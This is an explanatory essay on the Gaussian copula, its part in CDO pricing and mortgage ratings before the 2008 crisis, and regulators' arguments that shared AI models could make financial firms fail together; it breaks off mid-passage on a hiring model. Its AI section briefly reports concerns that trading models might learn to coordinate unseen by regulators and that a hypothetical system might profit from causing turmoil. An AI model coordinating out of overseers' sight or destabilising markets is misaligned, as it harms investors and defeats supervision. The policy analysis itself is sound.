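# The Gaussian copula, the 2008 crash and the risk of relying on the same AI models

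## How Li's formula models defaults that happen together

The Gaussian copula is a statistical formula for estimating how likely many borrowers are to default together. The statistician David X. Li introduced it to credit markets around 2000, and banks and rating agencies came to depend on it and on closely related formulas. In 2009 the journalist Felix Salmon blamed it in *Wired* for the financial crisis. Many institutions now rely on the same or similar AI models, and people who worry about this cite the copula as an earlier case of a shared model that failed all its users at once.

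### Why correlation decides who loses

A borrower defaults when it fails to pay what it owes on a loan or a bond. By the 1970s economists had a theory of default risk for a single company. The risk of a pool of loans is harder to model, and from the late 1990s a great deal of money depended on it because of a product called the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) describes how a CDO works. A bank sets up a separate legal company, which buys a pool of bonds or loans with money it raises by selling securities to investors. The securities are divided into ranked layers, or tranches. Losses on the pool fall first on the lowest tranche and reach the next one up only after wiping out the one below. Lower tranches pay more interest.

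In a simplified example, a pool holds a hundred equal loans. Each has a 2% chance of defaulting over five years, and a loan that defaults pays back nothing. The average loss is therefore 2% of the pool, however the borrowers are linked. The top tranche loses money only once losses pass 30% of the pool. If there are no links between the borrowers, thirty-one defaults are practically impossible, so the holders of the lower tranches bear every loss. If instead either all the borrowers default or none does, there is a 2% chance that all investors lose everything, including the holders of the top tranche, and otherwise there are no losses. Far more of the average loss then falls on the top tranche, which benefits the holders of the lower tranches.

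Default correlation is the tendency of borrowers to default together more often than independent borrowers would. Pricing a tranche requires an estimate of this correlation.

### Vasicek's large pool

Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, derived the first usable formula for the cases between those two extremes. In the 1980s he joined a firm that hoped to let banks swap their concentrated loan books for shares in one much larger pool. MacKenzie and Spears report that he needed a model of many loans going bad at once to set the terms of these swaps, though the banks did not take up the idea. He posed the problem in a note of February 1987 and solved it in *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek 1991), a confidential paper for the credit-modelling firm KMV. He eventually published the short derivation in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek 2002).

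A company defaults, in this model, if its assets are worth less than its debt on the day the loan falls due. Write the change in its asset value as a standard normal variable Xᵢ (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If p is the probability of default, the company defaults when Xᵢ falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For p = 0.02 the cutoff is −2.05. Correlation enters when Vasicek splits Xᵢ in two:

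Xᵢ = √ρ·Y + √(1−ρ)·Zᵢ

Y is common to all the companies, and one can read it as the state of the economy. Zᵢ is the company's own luck. The number ρ is the correlation between the asset values of any two companies. Once Y is known, nothing else connects the companies, and each defaults independently with probability

p(Y) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·Y)/√(1−ρ)).

In a very large pool individual luck averages out, so the share of loans that default simply equals p(Y). With p = 0.02 and ρ = 0.3, a middling economy (Y = 0) brings down 0.7% of the loans. A bad one (Y = −2) brings down about 13%. At Y = −3, and the economy does that badly or worse about once in 740 draws, 31% of the loans default. Since all the uncertainty now sits in Y, the distribution of the loss L follows directly:

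P[L ≤ x] = Φ((√(1−ρ)·Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p))/√ρ)

For losses of 30% of the pool, x = 0.30 and Φ⁻¹(x) is −0.524. With ρ = 0.3, the expression inside the outer brackets is (0.837 × (−0.524) + 2.054)/0.548, or 2.95. Φ(2.95) is 0.9984, so the chance that losses exceed 30% is 0.16%. With ρ = 0.6, the expression is 2.22 and the chance is 1.3%.

| Correlation ρ | Average loss | Chance of losing less than 0.5% | Chance of losing more than 10% | Chance of losing more than 30% |
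|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 11% | 0.4% | about 1 in 2.3 million |
| 0.3 | 2% | 43% | 3.7% | 0.16% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 71% | 5.4% | 1.3% |

Doubling the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 makes a loss to the top tranche eight times as likely. It also makes a nearly loss-free outcome more likely, so correlation is hard to judge from experience, because a highly correlated pool usually has few losses.

Although the model is called Gaussian, the losses on the pool do not follow a bell curve, even though the individual asset values do. Vasicek gives the example of a lender whose borrowers each have a 1% chance of default, with a correlation of 0.4 between their asset values. To be 99.9% sure of staying solvent, the lender needs capital of 11 times the standard deviation of its losses. If the losses followed a bell curve, 3.1 times would be enough.

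### From one period to default times

The companies in any bank's pool differ in how likely they are to fail, so when J.P. Morgan built CreditMetrics, the first widely used model of this family, it kept the correlated normal variables but replaced the formula with simulation. A computer drew a very large number of scenarios and counted the defaults in each. The *CreditMetrics Technical Document* (1997) gives an example of two companies, one with a 1.06% chance of defaulting within a year and the other with a 0.06% chance. The chance that both default is 0.0006% if they are independent and 0.06%, about a hundred times as high, if their asset values are perfectly correlated.

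Data on joint defaults were too thin to supply the correlations, so J.P. Morgan used share prices as a stand-in for asset values. Its researchers computed correlations between country and industry share indices from 190 weekly returns, less than four years of data, and then described each company as a mixture of indices. They put the typical average asset correlation in a portfolio at 20% to 35%. Default correlations are much lower. They estimated that an asset correlation of 40% to 60% typically translates into a default correlation of only 2% to 4%.

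Li knew Vasicek's derivation from a photocopy of a handwritten original. In an email to MacKenzie, he called it "one of the most beautiful math I had ever seen in practice". But Vasicek's model, like CreditMetrics, covered only a single period. Both gave the chance that a company would default by a certain date, but not when the default would happen.

Li borrowed his method of linking defaults from life insurance. He had taught at the University of Manitoba alongside Jacques Carriere, an actuary who was working on annuities for couples. Insurers priced these as if husbands and wives died independently of each other, although researchers had long known that the death of one spouse can hasten the death of the other (the "broken heart" syndrome). Frees, Carriere and Valdez (1995), in *Annuity Valuation with Dependent Mortality*, studied 14,947 contracts from a Canadian insurer and found strong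 dependence. Allowing for it reduced the value of an annuity by about 5%, because payments run until the second death, which comes sooner when the deaths are linked. They joined the spouses' mortality curves with a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. They used Frank's copula, not the Gaussian one. Li applied the same approach to companies, treating default as the equivalent of death.

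### Li's method, step by step

Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, starts by modelling the time until a company defaults as a random variable, instead of asking whether it defaults within a set period. T is the number of years until default, and F(t) is the probability that T is at most t. Li thought the usual one-year window was arbitrary and wasteful. A fifty-year-old has about a 0.6% chance of dying within a year but is almost sure to die within fifty, and the correlation between the deaths of a couple also depends on the window. That correlation can be calculated for any window from the joint distribution of the two times until death.

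Each borrower next needs its own default curve F. Rating agencies publish historical default rates, but Li preferred current market prices. He argued that agencies react slowly and that their ratings leave out much that is particular to a firm. The curve can be estimated from the prices of the company's bonds or from an asset swap spread, which is roughly the extra interest over a benchmark bank rate that an investor earns after exchanging a bond's fixed payments for floating ones. Suppose the spread is 3 percentage points a year and investors expect to recover half their money in a default. This spread then implies a default rate of about 6% a year. If the default rate is a constant h, the curve is F(t) = 1 − e^(−ht). A rate estimated this way is only partly a forecast of default, because spreads also reflect other factors, such as how easily the bond can be sold.

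Li now had a curve for each company and needed a joint distribution for all of them. He wrote that this problem "has no unique solution". For example, if two companies each have a 10% chance of defaulting within a year, the chance that both do could be anything from zero to 10%. It would be 1% if the defaults were independent, but every value in that range fits the two curves equally well.

Copulas put this freedom of choice in one place. Formally, a copula is a joint distribution of variables that are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Abe Sklar proved the central theorem about them in 1959. In the version that Laurent and Gregory (2002), in *Basket Default Swaps, CDO’s and Factor Copulas*, use, any joint distribution F whose individual distributions F1, ..., Fn are continuous has exactly one copula C such that

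F(t1, ..., tn) = C(F1(t1), ..., Fn(tn)).

A modeller can therefore always separate the individual curves from the dependence between them. Conversely, putting any copula on the right-hand side gives a proper joint distribution with the original curves. The modeller has to choose the copula, because Sklar's theorem doesn't specify which one to use.

Li discussed several and worked his examples with the Gaussian copula, the one contained in the multivariate normal distribution:

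F(t1, ..., tn) = Φn(Φ⁻¹(F1(t1)), ..., Φ⁻¹(Fn(tn)))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts each default probability into a position on the bell curve, and Φn is the joint distribution of n normal variables with a given table of correlations. With a correlation of 0.3, the two companies above have a 2.2% chance of both defaulting.

Li took the correlations from CreditMetrics. He showed that its one-year calculation was already a Gaussian copula with the asset correlation as its parameter, though its developers had never used the term. According to MacKenzie and Spears, this link to an established product helped the Gaussian version prevail over its rivals, as did its familiarity and the availability of commercial software for generating correlated normal numbers.

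To simulate defaults, a computer draws one normal number Yᵢ for each company, with the right correlations between them, and turns it into a default time by the rule Tᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(Yᵢ)). For a company with a default rate of 6% a year, a draw of −1.5 means default after about fourteen months, and a draw of 0 means default after eleven and a half years. Repeating this many thousands of times gives a distribution of default dates for the whole pool, which a bank can use to value any contract that depends on them. Li added these dates to the earlier models, and they are needed to value a contract that runs for several years or pays according to which borrower fails first.

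Li's example is a contract that pays one dollar at the first default among five borrowers, if it happens within two years. Each borrower has a default rate of 10% a year, and the interest rate is also 10%. If the five are independent, the first default arrives at a rate of 50% a year and the contract is worth $0.5823. If they are perfectly correlated, all five default at the same moment, so the pool behaves like a single borrower and the contract is worth $0.1648. Li's simulations of 50,000 runs gave $0.5830 and $0.1638. The contract is worth about three and a half times as much in the independent case, although each borrower's risk is the same in both.

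### What the formula leaves out

The Gaussian copula uses one correlation, ρ, for each pair of borrowers. A hundred borrowers make 4,950 pairs, and in practice few people tried to estimate a correlation for each. *Theoretical Problems in Credit Portfolio Modeling*, a talk Li gave long after the crisis, described the market's standard model as a copula with the same correlation for every pair (Li, 2017). Each correlation is also fixed, so the model cannot represent the way two firms may do well or badly independently in good years but fail together in a slump.

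The formula also doesn't describe how credit risk changes from day to day. Each company gets one random draw, which fixes its default date. Li himself asked how one could simulate a single period's return and use the result to decide default in five or even ten years. Laurent and Gregory worked out that credit spreads under such a copula tend to drift down as long as no company defaults, because survival is mildly good news about all of them, and jump when one does. In the basic model, spreads respond only to defaults or their absence, whereas real spreads also move on rumours and earnings reports.

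This mattered in practice to banks that had to hedge tranches daily. In the standard theory of derivatives, a contract's price equals the cost of a portfolio that reproduces its payments, but the Gaussian copula was not derived from any such argument. Li described the model as "not completely theoretically justified", said that it sometimes could not be made to match market prices, and called its hedging performance for certain tranches "pretty poor".

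The best-known limit concerns extremes. Tail dependence is the chance that one variable is extreme given that another is, in the limit of ever more extreme values. For two default times, take the chance that the first falls among its earliest fraction q of possible values, given that the second falls among its own earliest fraction q, and let q shrink:

λ = lim (q→0) P[F1(T1) ≤ q | F2(T2) ≤ q] = lim (q→0) C(q, q)/q

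For the Gaussian copula, λ is zero at every correlation below 1. This means that the more extreme one company's trouble is, the less likely the other is to be in equally extreme trouble. With ρ = 0.3, if one company is in trouble, the chance that the other is in equally extreme trouble is 22% for one-in-ten events, 5.6% for one-in-a-hundred events and 1.5% for one-in-a-thousand events. The result goes back to the statistician Masaaki Sibuya and was already known when Li wrote. Paul Embrechts, who co-wrote a 1999 paper on the pitfalls of correlation, recalls a coffee-break discussion with Li at a New York conference in March 1999, half a year before the first draft of Li's paper. His recollections appear in slides from RiskLab, a research group at ETH Zurich.

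According to the same slides, extreme events happen "fairly independently" far enough out. That is correct in the limit but easy to overstate for less extreme events. If the companies were truly independent, the three figures would be 10%, 1% and 0.1%, so at the one-in-a-thousand level the Gaussian copula still makes joint trouble fifteen times as likely as independence does. Vasicek's pool uses the same copula, and a high enough ρ gives it a substantial chance of ruinous losses. Li even listed the opposite complaint, that the correlation is too strong from a conditional point of view.

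Still, the choice of copula matters a good deal in the tail. The t copula is related to the Gaussian but has heavier tails, and under it the conditional chance levels off instead of falling toward zero. With four degrees of freedom and the same ρ of 0.3, it levels off at about 16%. The builders of CreditMetrics knew they had a choice. J.P. Morgan noted in a 1997 footnote that the normal distribution was not necessary and that one with fat tails would also do.

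## How the model spread, and what it did in the crisis

### The charge against the formula

In "The Formula That Killed Wall Street", published in *Wired* in February 2009, Salmon argued that Li had given bankers a single number for something nobody could really measure, and that they used it to turn almost any kind of debt into securities with the top credit rating, AAA. The CDO market grew from $275 billion in 2000 to $4.7 trillion in 2006. Many people knew the formula's faults. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, warned the banks that consulted him that it was not suitable for managing risk or for valuation. But the banks were making too much money to stop. When house prices fell across the United States, defaults that had seemed unrelated happened together, and securities that were supposed to be almost risk-free failed.

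The article blames Li less than its headline suggests. It quotes Kai Gilkes, who had spent ten years at rating agencies, as saying that "Li can't be blamed", and it faults the bankers who misinterpreted the model. But it says the model's main danger arose "not because any given trader adopted it but because every trader did".

Li took his correlations from CreditMetrics and used market prices, those of bonds and asset swaps, only for each borrower's own default curve. Salmon wrote incorrectly that Li inferred the correlations by checking whether the prices of credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure against a borrower's default, moved together for two borrowers. MacKenzie and Spears note that credit default swap prices could also supply the individual curves, but the correlations would still have to come from another source.

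The mistake affects the argument because Salmon blamed the low correlations on the short history of credit default swaps, which covered less than a decade of soaring house prices. Rating agencies did rely on data from those years, but mainly to estimate how likely each mortgage security was to default, and they based their correlations more on judgment and habit.

### Why banks kept a model their quants disliked

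In *A device for being able to book P&L* (profit and loss), MacKenzie and Spears (2014) looked for bankers who simply believed the formula, a problem that better education would have remedied, and found none. They drew on 114 interviews with people in the market. Twenty-nine of these took place before the crisis broke in the summer of 2007, so the interviewees had no reason yet to claim earlier doubts. Eight of the early interviews were with quants, the mathematicians who build banks' models. Five of the eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth, a junior quant at a hedge fund, liked its speed and flexibility but admitted that it underestimates extreme events. Five opinions are not many, but Salmon had also written that everybody knew the formula's faults.

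The most common complaint was that tranches of the same pool implied different correlations, a problem traders called the correlation skew. A trader can run the model backwards to find the correlation that would produce a tranche's price. In Vasicek's large pool, with a 2% chance of default on each loan, a top-tranche price that allows for a 1.3% chance of losses above 30% implies a correlation of 0.6. Correlation is supposed to be a property of the pool, so every tranche should imply the same figure, but the top tranche always implied a higher one than the middle tranches.

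One interviewee said investors wanted more than the model's fair return on the top tranche because buying it took effort. The model might give 0.03% a year over the benchmark interest rate, but no investor would read the prospectus and hire a lawyer for less than about 0.1%. Traders got around the skew with a version called base correlation, developed at J.P. Morgan, which uses different correlations for different levels of loss. One quant called it "an elaborate interpolation", because it matched market prices perfectly only by contradicting the model's assumption of a single correlation.

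Until about 2005, banks had no good alternative to the Gaussian copula for CDOs. Several then appeared, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that switched, and it was a small player in this market. They attribute this to banks using the model for much more than valuing CDOs.

Implied correlation let traders compare CDOs with different pools and tranches, provided that both sides used the same model. It could also keep a deal in place overnight. A hedge fund manager described agreeing on a correlation of 12% at the end of the day. If the prices of the underlying debts moved before morning, the two sides could work out a new price from the same 12%. But banks' versions of the model differed slightly. Two banks could turn the same correlation into returns of 0.99% and 1.01%, enough of a difference to spoil a trade. In 2004 J.P. Morgan tried to get everyone to quote prices with Vasicek's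 large-pool formula, which fits in a spreadsheet, but American rivals spread the word that J.P. Morgan's model was inaccurate. By 2006 traders were giving up using correlation to quote standard tranches, though they still used it in complicated deals.

Bonuses were a stronger reason. Most of these contracts ran for five to ten years, and traders wanted the bank to count all the expected profit on the day of the deal. Suppose a trader sells something worth $95 for $100. If the bank books the $5 at once, it counts toward this year's bonus, but if the bank spreads it over ten years, most of it arrives after the trader has left. Auditors became stricter about this after the energy company Enron, which had booked such profits indiscriminately, went bankrupt in 2001. They wanted valuations to rest on observable inputs, and nobody can observe a default correlation. But dealers had set up a market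 in standard tranches on fixed lists of companies, and auditors accepted the correlations implied by that market's prices as observed, partly because everyone used the same model to calculate them.

The auditors also had to believe that later price movements would not wipe out the profit, so the trader had to hedge by holding offsetting positions. The right size for a hedge depends on the model, and the bank's risk controllers almost always checked the size with a standard Gaussian copula. A trader who hedged with a different model would seem to them to be taking large risks, and they could block the trade.

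Each month, a service called Totem sent banks' trading desks imaginary CDOs to price, then shared all the desks' answers anonymously. A desk whose prices were too far from the average did not receive the results. Accountants and risk controllers used the results to judge their own traders, and the simplest way for traders to satisfy them was to use the standard model with much the same inputs as everybody else. J.P. Morgan did not adopt base correlation internally until a year after promoting it to others, and did so because the others were all using it by then.

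In November 2007 a quant described to the researchers what would happen to someone who invented a much better model. If the inventor's bank placed a huge bet based on it, the bank would have to hedge the position while it waited. Other banks would still be setting prices with the Gaussian copula, so the correct hedges would look wrong and could lose money for years. The inventor would be proved right long after leaving the bank. The alternative was to hedge by the old model, which the quant called "irrational". As long as the other banks kept the standard model, each bank had good reason to keep it too, whatever its own quants thought of it.

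### The correlation crisis of May 2005

Banks had an early warning of what could happen when many firms held the same position. They had been selling investors a product that copied the risks of the middle, or mezzanine, tranches of CDOs. In effect, the investors were insuring the banks against losses on those tranches. This left the banks with more insurance than they wanted, since they would lose money if its price fell, so they sold some of it to hedge funds. The hedge funds also sold insurance on the lowest tranches, which brought in more than they paid for the mezzanine insurance. They chose the amounts so that a general improvement or decline in companies' credit would have little effect on them.

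The trade was still exposed to a fall in correlation. If one company alone gets into trouble, the lowest tranche takes the loss and the mezzanine tranche is almost as safe as before. On 5 May 2005 the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) downgraded General Motors and Ford to "junk", in an economy that was otherwise doing well. According to people whom MacKenzie and Spears interviewed, one large hedge fund then decided to get out of the trade, which meant buying insurance on the lowest tranches. This pushed up the price of that insurance, and other funds with the same trade lost money and tried to get out as well. Several hedge funds and some banks had large losses. The skew became so steep that on some days no correlation value made the standard model match market prices.

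A banker told the *Financial Times* at the time that people had thought the models "almost infallible". One of the interviewees disagreed, saying no trader was stupid enough to think such a position was safe if correlation changed. Whatever the traders believed, the losses spread because so many firms held the same trade and tried to exit it at the same time. The banks kept using the same model afterwards.

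### How BBB mortgage debt became AAA

The trading desks that worked with the Gaussian copula every day also lost heavily in the financial crisis, but not enough to endanger their banks. A typical loss was a billion dollars, while MacKenzie and Spears estimate that it takes $20 billion to $50 billion to bring down a global bank. Many of the losses that large came from ABS CDOs, which pool asset-backed securities, mostly slices of mortgage pools. For ABS CDOs, mainly the rating agencies used the model.

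Ratings largely determined what investors could buy, since many funds had to avoid securities with low ratings and banks could hold much less capital against those with high ones. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, describes how one group at each agency rated mortgage securities and a separate group rated CDOs. When ABS CDOs appeared, the CDO group took its colleagues' ratings of the mortgage securities as given and analysed the pool much as if it consisted of company bonds. The group used models from the Gaussian copula family, but usually the older one-period kind, without the default times that Li had added.

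The agencies had very little evidence on how often mortgage securities default together, because few had ever defaulted. In November 2001 S&P released a program called CDO Evaluator, which used a correlation of 0.3 between securities from the same sector, such as two backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit), and between companies in the same industry. According to an interviewee, S&P had chosen the figure for companies partly because it gave results similar to those of the previous method. At the time 0.3 could have seemed cautious, since MacKenzie cites an estimated correlation of just 0.06 for losses on American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002.

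The share of a pool that could be rated AAA depended heavily on the correlation. In 2006 S&P assumed that a mortgage security rated BBB, near the bottom of what cautious investors may buy, had a 0.488% chance of defaulting within three years. For AAA the figure was 0.008%. Suppose a very large pool consists of such BBB securities and they pay nothing if they default. The AAA tranche can start at the level of loss that the pool has only a 0.008% chance of exceeding. By Vasicek's formula, that level is 27% of the pool if the correlation is 0.3, so 73% of the pool can be rated AAA. The AAA share falls to 45% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 4% at 0.8.

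Real deals were more complicated, but an interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage securities unprofitable. Out of curiosity, some CDO specialists at one agency tried in about 2006 to estimate the correlation from the mortgages themselves, and got about 0.8. They were not responsible for rating ABS CDOs and thought their method simplistic, so they never wrote it up.

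The correlation was so high because a mortgage security is already diversified. It pools loans from different parts of the country, so the bad luck of individual borrowers largely averages out. The remaining risk is mostly that house prices fall everywhere, and combining many such securities does little to reduce it. The agencies counted this diversification twice, once when they rated the securities and again when they rated the CDO. They did not make this mistake with CDO-squareds, whose pools consist of tranches of other company CDOs. A single group handled every layer of those and ran its model on the underlying companies, and the market for them stayed far smaller. This is good evidence that the division of labour mattered, and not just the agencies' wish for fees.

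The estimates of how often each security would default came from records that began only in the 1990s and covered almost continuously rising house prices and one mild recession. MacKenzie compares S&P's assumptions with what happened to subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007:

| Rating | S&P's assumed chance of default within three years | Actual share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
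| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

One crisis is not enough to show how much of this gap came from the default estimates and how much from the correlation, because highly correlated securities may go for years without defaults and then many of them default at once.

Banks exploited the agencies' methods. Anyone could download CDO Evaluator and check whether a planned deal would get the ratings it needed. Two interviewees told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still produce large AAA tranches, and a third interviewee's firm sold investment banks software to do this. Among securities with the same rating, the highest-yielding are usually the ones traders consider riskiest, so the search favoured securities with the most generous ratings.

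All this helped to make the model's assumptions false. By 2005 and 2006 CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB tranches of subprime securities. The previous buyers had studied the loans closely and could refuse to buy. CDO managers also complained about quality, but they had to fill their pools to earn their fees, so even lenders with a poor reputation found buyers. MacKenzie and Spears call this counterperformativity, meaning that using a model makes it less accurate. The agencies assumed few defaults and modest correlation, and the market that grew up around their ratings produced a huge number of defaults at the same time. MacKenzie was more cautious in his earlier article, where he called it a plausible hypothesis that ABS CDOs had loosened mortgage lending, and pointed out that falling house prices and unemployment also caused defaults.

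### Where the losses fell

Citigroup lost $34 billion on ABS CDOs, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund put total losses on ABS CDOs at $290 billion, the largest category in its $1.4 trillion estimate for the whole crisis.

The safest tranches of CDOs paid only about 0.25% a year over the benchmark rate, and few outside investors wanted them. Banks that assembled ABS CDOs kept many of these tranches or paid AIG and others to insure them, so CDOs spread risk less widely than they were supposed to. MacKenzie describes a trading group at Morgan Stanley that was sceptical enough about mortgages to bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage securities. But the group also took on the risk of the top tranches of ABS CDOs, which were safe only if the BBB securities did not fail together, and it lost $9 billion on them.

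Goldman Sachs came through the crisis almost unharmed. It had modelled ABS CDOs with default probabilities and correlations taken from market prices, while other banks and the rating agencies relied on past defaults. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that this may partly explain why Goldman began to bet against subprime mortgages in late 2006. This is only a hypothesis, because lawsuits against Goldman prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

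### Who or what was to blame

MacKenzie and Spears conclude that Salmon was "quite wrong to focus on David Li". The evidence supports them, because the agencies' models mostly did not include Li's contribution. They accept that the Gaussian copula family played a part in the crisis, but say that its effects depended on how organisations used it. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, a former quant, was similarly sympathetic, writing in *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game* that quants rarely have real power and are easy to blame when a model fails. In an introduction to the same post, the finance blogger Yves Smith went further, denying that anyone had used the formula to create ABS CDOs. That is largely true of Li's own version but not of the wider family, which includes CDO Evaluator.

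Wilmott, one of the critics quoted in *Wired*, wrote a response, *Copulas and Cults*, that put more of the blame on poor training and "blind-following-the-blind behaviour" throughout finance. But the interviews suggest that many people could see what was wrong with the model and used it anyway because their pay and their permission to trade depended on it.

Leverage, the use of borrowed money, also arguably mattered more than any model. A 4% loss ruins a bank with $3 of its own capital for every $100 of assets, while an investor who has borrowed nothing loses only 4% of their money. Banks had also set up funds that bought mortgage securities with short-term loans, and the funds were in trouble as soon as lenders stopped renewing those loans. ABS CDOs played only a small part in the failure of Lehman Brothers. Still, leverage is hard to separate from the ratings, because the AAA ratings let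 banks hold so little capital against these tranches.

Salmon's remark about every trader adopting the formula is more accurate than his headline, but it needs correcting. The traders who shared the formula lost amounts that their banks could survive. Banks' and investors' shared reliance on the ratings of two agencies was more dangerous. S&P and Moody's each rated 85% to 95% of all CDOs, and both assumed a correlation of about 0.3 for securities from the same sector.

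The Gaussian copula stayed in use after the crisis. When it again failed to reproduce the prices of the top tranches, banks stopped assuming that creditors always recover 40% after a default and let the recovery rate fall in bad times. That was usually enough to make the model fit. The copula also remained common outside the CDO market. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street is Alive and Well* cites a 2011 finding by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, that 83% of the banks using copulas to model losses from causes such as fraud and system failures used a Gaussian one.

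## The arguments that carry the warning to AI

People who cite 2008 as a warning about AI often combine two different arguments. Financial regulators mostly worry about shocks. If many firms rely on the same model and conditions change in a way it handles badly, the firms all get into trouble at once. Computer scientists who study hiring have shown that firms that share a model can make worse decisions even without a shock, and even if the model is more accurate than what each of them used before.

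### How AI could make financial firms alike

Gary Gensler and his research assistant Lily Bailey made an early version of the argument about shocks in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020). Gensler had chaired the US derivatives regulator and was then teaching at MIT. He and Bailey argued that wide use of deep learning, which finds patterns in data with many-layered neural networks, could make the financial system more uniform and more fragile.

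Some of the uniformity would come from data, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same predictions. A few datasets dominate some fields, as Google's do for road traffic. Firms may also settle on similar designs, partly because few people can build these models and many of those people trained together. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) highlighted this "apprentice effect" from the paper. Chatbots that give similar investment advice could send the customers of different firms into the same trades. Models at different firms might also learn to coordinate, and regulators might find out only afterwards, because nobody can fully explain a deep network's output.

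Gensler and Bailey expected existing rules to fall short. They thought lightly regulated start-ups would adopt deep learning faster than large banks, moving some business to firms with less supervision. But stricter rules could also increase uniformity by pushing firms toward the same approved models or the same few suppliers. Auditors and risk controllers similarly pushed banks toward the Gaussian copula.

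According to Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, the paper's comparison with 2008 is to the financial sector's overreliance on the rating agencies S&P, Moody's and Fitch to assess CDOs. This is closer to what happened than the story that the Gaussian copula caused the crash.

Axios suggested that the simplest remedy might be to make financial institutions hold more capital. Capital absorbs losses whatever model caused them, so regulators would not first have to work out which models are alike.

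Gensler repeated the warning as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2023 he told Bloomberg that AI could cause "the crisis of 2032 or 2028". Regulatory Compliance Watch's *‘Deep learning’ foreshadows risks, says Gensler* reports that he compared the herding he feared with subprime mortgages before 2008, the dot-com bubble and the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. People herded in all three without deep learning, so the case against AI must be that it makes herding more likely or harder to notice.

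In the podcast interview *On AI in Finance*, Gensler (2026), back at MIT, predicted that a dominant model would be at the core of some future crisis, maybe in the 2030s. He expects one or two large language models to dominate in the United States, and one or two in China, with many financial firms relying on them. Thousands of banks and insurers could lose such a model at once in an outage, or they might all follow it in the same direction while it was running. An outage is easier to deal with because firms would notice it immediately and could keep a second supplier ready, whereas a shared misjudgment can go unnoticed for years, as it did in the mortgage ratings. Gensler estimates that 80% to 90% of the AI in finance is still the pattern-finding machine learning of 2015 to 2020, so the reliance on large language models that he predicts is still far from current practice.

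The economist Jon Danielsson (2026) argues in his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that a cyber attack on a calm day is a costly operational problem, but that it can turn into a financial crisis if the system is already under stress, as it was during the rush for cash in March 2020. The same is probably true of AI outages.

Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann had earlier listed "risk monoculture and oligopolies" among the ways AI could destabilise finance, in VoxEU's *How AI can undermine financial stability*. They think AI does this by interacting with weaknesses finance already has, such as bad incentives, or situations like a bank run, where each person has more reason to act the more others do. Bonuses and accounting rules were weaknesses of this kind in the CDO market.

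In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described how firms could end up with the same model without intending to (Hall, 2024). He imagined a deep-learning trader called Val that estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. If Val outperforms people, investors move their money to it and to similar systems, and human traders leave the market. Once firms agree on the best way to build a Val, nobody has a financial reason to fund a different approach. Prices become more accurate in good times. But as more money goes into the same opportunities, traders have to borrow more to keep up their returns, so an unexpected change does more damage.

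Hall's historical parallel was LTCM rather than the Gaussian copula. LTCM was a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, and in the mid-1990s banks and other funds hired mathematicians to pursue the same kind of trade. LTCM nearly collapsed after Russia's 1998 financial crisis, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

Hall also imagined Flo, a system that predicts what other traders will do and might learn that turmoil is profitable. Flo could make a shock worse even if no other firm used the same model. His proposals included testing trading systems together in simulated markets, stress tests for hidden destabilising behaviour, and an off switch. He stressed that he was describing a possible future. A Dutch regulator's survey had found that trading firms used machine learning widely, but mostly simple regression rather than neural networks.

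### Whether firms' models would really be alike

Hall conceded that AI traders could be as diverse as human ones if firms gave them different data, settings and time horizons. Angelo Calvello, who co-founded an investment firm that uses deep learning, thinks diversity is much more likely than uniformity. In Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, he argues that two managers using the same type of network on the same problem would still have to choose their data, how to clean it, the size of the network and how often to retrain it, and that each choice makes their models more different. He sees the real monoculture in traditional quantitative investing, where firms have used the same few methods for decades, and cites the "quant quake" of 2007 as an example of the resulting herding.

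That example also counts against him, because the funds in the quant quake were competitors with their own models and still ended up selling together. The two main rating agencies also had separate CDO models with much the same assumption about correlation. Models can differ in many details and still be wrong in the same direction if they are built from the same historical data and for the same goal. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated markets, two highly capable language models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker ones from the same company.

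Calvello's reply is also mainly about firms that build their own models. A small bank that rents a language model makes few of the choices on his list. He himself points out that more than 1,000 institutions already use one investment platform, BlackRock's Aladdin.

### Worse decisions without a shock

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) mention the financial crisis in the introduction to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, but their proof does not depend on a crisis. They cite the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who compared lenders' converging methods of assessing credit to a crop that a single bug can destroy. The methods "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". This suggests that a more accurate shared algorithm helps in normal times and hurts in a crisis. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether such an algorithm always helps in normal times.

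In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can observe. A firm can rank the candidates by its own judgment, with errors independent of the other firm's, or it can use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking if both use it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list still available. The measure of success is the total value of the two people hired.

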